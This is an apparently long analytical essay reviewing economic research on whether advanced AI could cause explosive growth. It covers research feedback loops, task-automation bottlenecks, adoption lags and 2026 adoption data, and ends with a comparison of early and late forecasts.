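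The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One of the estimates they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the first quantity from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%, so 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. On the other hand, making engineers faster speeds up research by a smaller proportion, because research also needs experiments.

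In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think the evidence supports little more than that. The same few researchers wrote much of this literature. Davidson and Eth co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and Whitfill worked on this paper and both attempts to measure the computing constraint. Their papers share data and equations, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

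### What faster AI research would do to the economy

A strong feedback loop would bring forward the date of capable AI. It would not by itself make the economy grow faster, because the abilities that improve algorithms may differ from the ones most firms would pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind narrow and the second broad. Algorithms are quick to test, which suits reinforcement learning, but a system learning biology may have to wait for slow, expensive laboratory results. AI could therefore become superhuman at software and mathematics, and speed up its own development, while improving much more gradually at running clinical trials or building sites.

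The gap might close quickly if an AI that is very good at algorithms discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in the fields where examples are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

Revenue from the rest of the economy can also speed up AI research. Better AI earns its developer more money to spend on computers and data, which eases the limits that software can't remove. This can happen inside one company long before it shows up in national accounts, and to some extent it already does. But investors currently fund most of these companies' spending, and they will eventually want to see sales. If AI improves mainly at AI research, sales may not grow fast enough to pay for the next round of computers.

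A forecaster who expects the loop to take off in 2028 must therefore still estimate how much world output rises when AI improves by a given amount. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on the size of this effect, and the evidence they found weighed against early dates. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

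## From capable AI to faster growth, and the bottlenecks on the way

AI that could do people's work would restore the old feedback loop between output, workers and ideas, because a country could build more workers the way it builds factories. Whether this would push growth to 30% a year depends mainly on how much work still needs people and how quickly that amount shrinks.

### A workforce that an economy can build

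In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Anton Korinek describes how the scarcest input to production has changed. Before industrialisation it was land. Once machines and technology began to accumulate, it was labour. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since. If AI and robots could replace people, labour would no longer be scarce.

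*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this research, includes the simplest model. If machines can do everything a worker does, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If we measure output in machines, A is how many new machines one machine can make in a year. When A is 1 and the economy reinvests 30% of its output, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year before wear and tear, even if the machines never improve. If A also rises every year, the growth rate rises too.

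Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how cheap machine workers would have to be for this process to produce 30% growth without any new technology. If the economy saves 20% of its output, the computing needed to do an average worker's job can cost at most about $15,000. They estimated that it actually cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs.

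That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, a machine worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But chip prices were halving about every 2.5 years, which would bring $150,000 down to about $9,400 in a decade. A bigger omission is the cost of robots, since Erdil and Besiroglu put a modern industrial robot at roughly $100,000. If every machine worker cost that much, the economy would have to save about three quarters of its output under their formula. Someone who expects cheap software but expensive robots has good reason to expect much slower growth.

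### Conditions for explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek show that growth can take off even if machines do not match people at everything, provided that machines and labour are "gross substitutes". This means that the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is above 1. At zero, the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, a shortage of workers eventually limits output however many machines there are, while above 1, adding machines can sustain growth on its own. Estimates for today's economy are not above 1, so growth from adding machines alone is soon limited by a shortage of workers.

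The effect on growth also depends on which work machines take over. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines would build more machines. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It may speed up growth if huge numbers of machine researchers can usefully work in parallel, but other limits on research could keep growth bounded.

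*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the model's condition for explosive growth is that AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth states that growth speeds up if output more than doubles when an economy doubles all the inputs it can accumulate by investing. Roodman's example with four inputs meets this condition. AI that replaced labour would make labour one of those inputs.

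Erdil and Besiroglu quantify this condition using an estimate, from US data, that doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the machines also doubles production at a given level of productivity, doubling both machines and research spending raises output 2.5-fold, and growth accelerates. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines raised production by only a little over 60%, since 1.6 times 1.25 is 2. They consider 60% low compared with what economists measure today. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth this century about a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

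Natural resources make the condition harder to meet. In one version of the model that Trammell and Korinek describe, growth settles at the yearly improvement in technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy cannot accumulate. Today those inputs are mostly labour and receive about two thirds of income, so a 1% yearly improvement in technology produces 1.5% growth. If machines replaced labour and only natural resources remained fixed, with 5% of income, the same improvement would produce 20% growth. With a resource share of 10%, growth would be 10%. The model therefore predicts a very large acceleration, but whether growth passes 30% depends on the resource share, which is small and could change a lot.

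Full automation could also arrive without any further breakthrough in AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine that can do all of a worker's tasks can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. If that machine cost seven times as much as a worker today, and wages grew by 2% a year, it would become competitive in about a century. This argument supports an eventual acceleration in growth much better than an early one.

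### How much the remaining tasks matter

AI will probably take over some tasks long before others, so economists also study the period of partial automation. Aghion and colleagues build on the economist William Baumol's observation that as an industry such as farming becomes very productive, its products get cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Spending shifts towards essential work that is hard to speed up, and that work increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

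Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and its workers are spread evenly across them, so that each task gets one unit of labour and total output is 1. AI then makes half of the tasks free. The workers who did them move to the other half, where each task now gets two units. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, total output equals the amount of the scarcest task, so it doubles.

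If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, people can partly make up for the scarce tasks by using more of the free ones. Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/x over all tasks, where x is how much of each task gets done. The free half of the tasks adds nothing to the average, because 1/x is zero when x is unlimited. For the other half, x is 2, so 1/x is 1/2. The average over all tasks is therefore 1/4, and output rises to 4.

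In general, if a fraction f of tasks still needs people and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that AI makes free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Automating the last few tasks matters most because the workers it frees are spread over fewer remaining tasks. With 100 tasks, automating one adds about 1% to the labour on each of the other 99. When only two human tasks are left, automating one doubles the labour on the other. An AI that is brilliant at half of all tasks would therefore add much less to output than one that is adequate at 90% of them. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, the economist Ben Jones similarly concludes that in research, covering more tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few.

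The table shows total gains, and the growth rate depends on how long they take to arrive. A hundredfold rise in output takes about 17.5 years at 30% annual growth. Spread over 50 years, the same rise would require growth of less than 10% a year, so slow adoption could prevent explosive growth even if 90% of tasks became free.

The example overstates the gains from AI in one respect, because no task would really be free. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. Large gains would therefore require far more chips, or software that needs much less computation than a brain.

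### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the slowest essential tasks "weak links" because they limit total output. Within each task in their model, firms use whichever is cheaper, machines or people. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is only 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. A single job can include both fast, automated tasks and weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

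Two of their calculations show how strong the effect can be. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI did all the tasks that software now does with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

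That last figure is so low partly because the calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they instead moved to physical work, which also accounts for about a third of output, and were as productive as the people already doing it, the same model would give a rise of about 48%, or a doubling if the elasticity were 0.5. Office workers could not all become good electricians quickly, so the actual rise in the first few years would probably be between the results of the two calculations.

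The elasticity of 0.3 is open to dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu use published estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, which measure how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for this purpose because they include firms switching tasks from people to machines, which the model counts separately as automation. They also point out that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing could not easily replace other inputs. Their argument for a low figure is fairly convincing, but the table above shows that a low figure does not rule out very large gains. Even with an elasticity of zero, automating 99% of tasks raises output a hundredfold.

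Jones and Tonetti also estimate that past productivity growth depended mostly on automating new tasks. They calculate that if American firms had stopped doing this in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

They then run two simulations of the future. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume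 people get better at their work.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* also predicts that growth explodes if a number Φ, which measures how strongly output, ideas and automation feed back into one another, is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the slower one, which is based on American business. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth equals population growth multiplied by Φ/(1 − Φ). With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19% annual growth, and a Φ of 0.90 gives 9%. No one can measure the feedback precisely enough to tell 0.90 from 0.95, or 0.95 from 1.05, so long-run growth in the slower simulation is almost unknown. The prediction for the next few decades is more robust, because the economy approaches its long-run rate very slowly.

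Critics of the simulations disagree about why they show slow growth. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

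The assumed speed of automation seems to matter at least as much as the weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated about 1.7% of its remaining human tasks each year, and the computer industry about 4%. In their model, when labour's share of income is steady, automating 1% of the remaining tasks adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth. Growth of 30% would therefore require firms to automate about a sixth of the remaining tasks every year. That is roughly four times the computer industry's rate, but a forecaster who expects AI to be able to do all white-collar work by 2030 could find it plausible for some years, even with weak links.

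The historical automation rates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated them by asking an OpenAI research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share had been automated in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rates were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

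### Data as a limit on automation

The models so far do not explain why some tasks take longer to automate than others. In *Data-Driven Automation* (June 2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia suggest that the reason is data. An AI system may need detailed records of a kind of work before it can do it well, and those records exist only if someone has been doing the work. In their model, every task generates data as people or machines perform it. More data makes machines better at the task, though with diminishing returns, until they become cheaper than people.

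Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how those diminishing returns compare with the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When tasks can easily replace one another, the economy concentrates on the ones that machines already do well. Those tasks produce more data, and the others may never be automated. If substitution is difficult, the economy has to keep doing the tasks that machines do badly, so data about them builds up until machines can do them too. Complementarity between tasks therefore causes a bottleneck in the short run but helps remove it in the long run. Full automation also follows if data from each task is useful for similar tasks and those links connect the whole economy.

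Without growth in the stock of machines, the last part of this process is very slow, because the share of tasks done by people falls as a power of time and each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share were proportional to 1/t, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. Aghion and colleagues instead consider an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so every halving takes the same time, and find that it can grow at a steady rate.

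Growth still explodes in Farboodi and colleagues' model once the economy can invest in more machines. Data does not wear out, and it both improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. These results mostly concern the long run, so they don't help much in choosing between 2040 and 2100. But they are a reason to expect automation to come quickly in work that companies record in detail and much later elsewhere.

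### Why one estimate is only 0.07 percentage points

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the next ten years. At that rate, output after a decade would be about 0.7% higher than without AI.

The estimate is the share of the economy's costs in tasks that AI can profitably take over within ten years, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. The result is small because both numbers are small. For instance, if AI took over tasks that make up 5% of costs and did them for about 15% less, the gain would be 0.7%. The method counts only savings on work that the economy already does, so it leaves out a machine workforce that grows as output grows and research that speeds up because machines do it.

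In a reply that Jones and Tonetti cite, Aghion and Bunel used a method similar to Acemoglu's but questioned some of his empirical choices. They estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, ten times his figure. Even that would raise world growth only from about 3% to less than 4%.

Acemoglu's method is reasonable for AI that saves firms some money on a limited set of tasks. It does not work for AI that can do nearly everything, because multiplying task shares by cost savings ignores what the freed workers go on to do. If half of all tasks became free, his method would give a gain of 50%, but output in the earlier example at least doubled. His figure is a forecast that AI will not take over much work by the mid-2030s. It tells us little about how fast the economy would grow if AI did, so someone could accept it and still expect explosive growth in the 2060s.

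### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu's review, the most systematic attempt to weigh these considerations, sets three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. The three arguments are the feedback from research, the rapid build-up of machine workers, and a one-off jump in output from automating most tasks within a short period. The third argument does not require full automation, but Erdil and Besiroglu trust it less than the other two because nobody knows how many tasks would still need people or how many years the gain would take.

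Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth. They consider it unlikely for five of them:

- governments restrict AI;
- land, energy or physical capital can't expand quickly enough;
- automation spreads slowly from easy tasks to hard ones;
- AI systems are too unreliable to use widely without supervision;
- official statistics miss much of the growth.

They consider it very unlikely for the other four: research gets harder than expected, customers prefer human workers, earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and physics sets a limit.

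They find slow automation more compelling than most of the others. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. They think the process could hardly take longer than 30 to 40 years, and the same rise over 35 years would average 30% a year. But that puts their slowest case right at the threshold and assumes an enormous total gain. A hundredfold rise over 35 years would average only 14% a year.

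They reply that growth would be uneven. Suppose that AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.5. By the formula above, the first year adds about 2% to output. The year in which the share of tasks left to humans falls from 8% to 7% adds 31%, and the year in which it falls from 3% to 2% more than doubles output. Slow automation could therefore still end in a few years of explosive growth, if machines can eventually do the last tasks and firms have enough machines to do them.

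The objection that customers will prefer human workers fails on similar arithmetic. Even if a quarter of all tasks had to stay human and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were only a third, output could rise eightfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if that rise happened within about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5–10% of tasks is more realistic, which would allow much larger gains.

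Nine objections can add up to a strong case against explosive growth even if each is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that an "unlikely" objection has a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth and a "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be 36%. If they all depended on the same underlying fact, so that the less likely ones could hold only when the others did, it would be 85%. Erdil and Besiroglu believe the objections are closely related, because very capable AI would help get around several of them at once. They put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if AGI arrives this century, and regard anything below 20% as unreasonably low.

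Their introduction also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, without assuming that AGI arrives. That is consistent with their even odds conditional on AGI only if AGI this century is almost certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance of agreed AGI by 2100. Multiplying by that chance lowers the even odds to 40% and Davidson's 30% to 24%. These results are rough because the definitions of AGI differ.

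Erdil expects AI to automate all remote work only around 2045, which shows that someone can expect capable AI relatively late and still give explosive growth a high chance. Conversely, someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2035, but sees even odds that explosive growth follows by 2100, has a median date of 2100 for that growth. With Davidson's 30% instead of even odds, the median would not fall this century.

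## How long adoption takes

Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could forecast a transformed economy in 2040 or in 2075, depending on how long firms and governments take to adopt AI, a process economists call diffusion. Past technologies took from two years to more than a century to reach the average country, so choosing the wrong precedent can shift a forecast more than a mistake about the AI itself.

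### From a working system to a changed economy

Before a hospital lets a machine make medical decisions, it has to find out how often the machine is wrong, and rare errors take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that the machine fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. A hospital with 50 such cases a day would need 600 days, and it might have to start over for a new version of the machine.

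Tests can also mislead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

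Once a firm trusts a system, the firm has to change how it works. Employees know many things that nobody has written down, and a machine can't use that knowledge until someone records it or the machine learns it on the job. Staff need training, and the costs of using a tool can exceed its price. The economic historian Paul David (2000) notes in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Regulators may have to approve the new method, and someone has to be liable when it causes harm.

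The total delay depends on whether the steps in adoption overlap. If testing takes two years, reorganisation three and a change in the law four, adoption takes nine years when the steps happen one after another and four when they all start at once.

### Electric power in American factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David first used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but factories were slow to switch to electric power.

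| Date | Electric share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1920s | passes 50% |

At first, factory owners had little to gain from replacing steam with electricity. As the History News Network describes, a steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one huge engine, with the floors stacked around it and all the drive belts running at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor still had the same building and belts.

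The big gains from electric power came when machines got their own motors. Owners could then arrange a factory around the flow of work, but this required different hiring and training, and a lot of experimenting. David links the spread of these motors to a surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after Edison's first power stations.

Some of that wait occurs because a technology can work well and spread fast while barely changing national productivity statistics. Suppose a new method halves production costs and spreads along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Its yearly contribution to productivity growth peaks when about 59% of production has switched. When only 10% has switched, the contribution is little more than a quarter of that peak. David likewise finds that, in general, a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after the halfway mark.

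Forty years is probably too long a lag to add to a date for AGI. According to David, engineers didn't have the main components of a universal electricity supply until around 1902–03. The price of power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before that and by 6.8% a year in the decade after. Counting from 1903, factories took roughly twenty years to pass the halfway mark in switching to electricity. Twenty years is the fairer comparison because AGI would be a mature technology by definition, and firms would already have spent years reorganising around weaker AI. David warns against using either figure, because the path of a new technology depends on private and public decisions that nobody has made yet.

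### Whether lags have shortened

A single technology may be unrepresentative, so economists have measured many. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Both averages cover only the time until a technology arrives in a country. Both papers measure separately how heavily people then use it.

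| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have clearly shortened for digital technologies, though by less than the bottom rows suggest. The 4G figure counts everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Data that end in 2023 also cannot show a forty-year lag for a technology invented in 2009. Some of the long lags, meanwhile, are measured from a very early stage. For example, Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, decades before good electric cars were on sale.

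Extending the trend to AI gives no firm answer. In advanced economies, the lag is about 0.7% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, which implies a lag of about ten years for a technology invented in 2022. Using only technologies invented after 1990 gives about one year, but that estimate is based on 12 observations of three mobile-phone standards.

A technology's arrival in a country is also only the start of its adoption. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues put average use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. This gap matters for explosive growth because forecasters define it by world output. If countries with 60% of world output grew by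 30% a year and the rest by 5%, the world would grow by 20%.

### What a lag does to the growth rate

In the earlier bottleneck calculation, AI that made half of all tasks free could raise output fourfold. The table shows that gain, and two larger ones, spread over different periods.

| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15% a year | 7% | 3.5% |
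| 10-fold | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% |

These rates come on top of ordinary growth, taken here as 3% a year. If the fourfold rise takes ten years, total growth is about 18% a year, which would be a sharp break with the past. If it takes forty years, total growth is a little under 7% a year, which would be a long boom. For total growth to reach 30% a year, firms would have to complete the fourfold rise in about six years.

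A lag lowers the growth rate only if it spreads adoption out over time. If every firm waited ten years for a change in the law and then installed AI at once, the burst of growth would come ten years later but be just as steep. Electrification spread factory by factory, and most of the obstacles to AI also differ between firms and industries. Someone who expects adoption to take decades should therefore think explosive growth less likely, as well as expecting it later. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists adoption lags among economists' reasons for expecting growth close to its past trend.

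### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if AI improves very fast. They separate three kinds of progress that people often treat as one. Methods are advances in what AI can do, such as large language models. Applications are products built on those methods, and adoption is what people and firms do with the products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of a language model, a code editor built on it, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. A last stage, adaptation, can require changes to organisations and laws.

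Each stage has its own speed limit. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from their own driving data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

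In September 2025 they answered their critics in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many readers had taken disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 as support for the forecast of slow change, but they rejected this because the forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. They also argued that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

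Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, asked why *AI as Normal Technology* barely discusses AI that improves itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that most obstacles to using AI lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself. Another critic, in the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will eventually change.

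Their case is strongest in medicine, transport and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and regulators already control the pace of adoption. It is weaker as a general forecast because some of the limits they expect are policies they recommend, such as keeping people accountable for what AI does. They describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. A government that feared losing a race with another country might reject those policies.

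### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Factory owners benefited from electricity only after they redesigned their factories. By contrast, office workers already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, and a supplier can improve the product overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

AI can also do some of the installation. Connecting a new system to a firm's old databases is mostly programming, which AI does well, and AI could read years of emails and manuals to work out undocumented procedures. It could also help design and run tests of itself, although someone would have to check that those tests were fair.

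Competition puts pressure on firms that delay adopting AI, and new firms can organise themselves around it from the start. But if these new firms began with 1% of a market of fixed size and grew by 50% a year, they would still need almost ten years to take half of it. Competition is also weak in courts, state schools and many hospitals. Even where it is fierce, rivals may use up the gains from AI trying to beat each other. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file more documents, lawyers adopt it quickly without helping the court decide more cases.

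The best argument for short lags is that electricity and computers were tools that people had to learn to use. An AI that could do a whole job, including asking questions when its instructions were unclear, could join a firm much as a new employee does. Firms hire people in weeks, without redesigning the office. If AI reaches that level, the time it took to adopt earlier machines is a poor guide, and the remaining delays will come mostly from law, liability and trust. The history of those machines is probably the best guide available if AI stays a tool that needs close supervision.

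### Robots and physical work

Automating physical work such as plumbing or nursing takes time because someone has to build the robots. Suppose the world needed a billion general-purpose robots and factories made a million in the first year. If production doubled every year, the total would reach a billion in about ten years. If production grew by 30% a year, it would take about 22. At $100,000 each, the rough price of a modern industrial robot, a billion robots would cost about a year of world economic output. Cheaper designs and robots that help make robots would shorten the buildout, but robots also have to pass safety tests among people, as self-driving cars have had to.

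Office work would therefore probably change first, and the gains would arrive in two waves. Spread over ten years, the 48–100% rise in output from Jones and Tonetti's model would add only 4–7 percentage points to annual growth, even if the displaced office workers did well in physical jobs. Explosive growth could begin only once the robots arrived, or once AI researchers discovered new technology in the meantime.

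### What firms were doing with AI in 2026

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Census Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Use rises with firm size, reaching about 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

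*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months. If it kept rising by four percentage points every six months, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2029. That would be much faster than electrification, but the comparison favors AI because David's figures measure how much factory power was electric, while the Census counts a firm that uses AI for a single function.

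Measures of how deeply people use AI are less impressive.

- The share of workers using generative AI rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). But Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports that the share of working-age adults using it at work every day barely moved in the year to August 2025, from 12.1% to 12.6%.
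- In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026 but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).
- Only 6% of the AI users in another survey of small-business workers let it run tasks with minimal human involvement, and about one worker in ten had been offered formal training, according to MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

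Effects on productivity are smaller still. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of their firms used AI, but it had raised sales per employee by an average of only 0.29% in three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers fit the early part of an S-shaped curve, when even a very useful technology adds little, but they would look much the same if AI were never going to add much.

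Adoption is further along in software development. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (AI as Normal Technology) cites *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has sped up the writing, and they expect people to keep doing the rest.

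The numbers fit that explanation. If developers had spent about 26% of their time writing code, making that step eight times faster and changing nothing else would raise total output by 30%. The 26% share is within the 9–61% range that earlier studies found. Making the writing instantaneous would raise the gain only to about 36%. The calculation assumes that eight times as many lines of code means eight times as much useful work, which favors AI.

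It is much less certain that people will keep deciding and checking. By Anthropic's own count, AI already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, which includes many decisions about what to try. Anthropic is unusual, though, because it has staff who understand AI and strong reasons to use it. If ordinary software firms soon report that their number of releases is rising as fast as their lines of code, the argument that offices will take decades to adopt AI will look weak, although robots will still take years to build.

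## Why one forecast says 2040 and another says 2100

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to have transformed the economy by 2040 and another by 2100. Both mean that AI can do most kinds of work and that most firms and public bodies have handed that work over to it. The early forecaster expects AI to reach this ability in 2032 and allows eight years for adoption. The late forecaster expects it in 2050, the conditional median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and allows fifty years. Their disagreement about when AI reaches this ability accounts for only 18 of the 60 years between their forecasts, and the other 42 come from how long they expect adoption to take.

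### Changing one input at a time

The fifty years in the later forecast consist of three consecutive delays. Factories need 22 years to build a billion robots, because production starts at a million a year and grows by 30% a year. Firms, courts and regulators then need 20 years to reorganise, about as long as American factories took to get halfway through switching to electric power once the technology was mature. The last hard tasks take another eight years.

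The early forecaster expects robot production to double every year, giving 255 million robots in eight years, which she considers enough. Reorganisation takes five years and the last tasks take three, but both happen while the robots are being built, so the total is still eight years. These inputs are invented, though the robot and factory figures follow from the evidence on adoption.

The table gives each forecaster one of the other's inputs at a time.

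| Input taken from the other forecaster | Early forecast (2040) becomes | Late forecast (2100) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Date of capable AI | 2058 | 2082 |
| Years to build the robots | 2054 | 2086 |
| Years to reorganise firms and institutions | 2052 | 2085 |
| Years to automate the last tasks | 2040 | 2095 |
| Whether the three delays overlap | 2048 | 2072 |

No single change closes half of the gap. The early forecast depends most on when the AI arrives, because everything after that happens quickly. The late forecast depends most on whether the delays overlap, which moves it by 28 years even if each delay stays the same length. This may help explain why people with early dates argue mostly about AI and people with late dates argue mostly about institutions.

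Only the early forecaster expects explosive growth. If AI eventually raises output tenfold, it adds about 33% a year to growth if the increase takes eight years, but less than 5% a year if it takes fifty. The late forecaster would therefore answer "never" instead of 2100 if asked when explosive growth will happen.

### When the inputs are probabilities

Most forecasters would give probabilities for each step instead of fixed dates. As an illustration only, using separate sources, multiplying the Forecasting Research Institute experts' 80% chance of AGI by 2100 by Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth if AGI arrives gives a 40% chance of explosive growth this century. The median date for explosive growth would then fall after 2100 or not exist, even though the experts' median date for AGI, after conversion, is around 2057.

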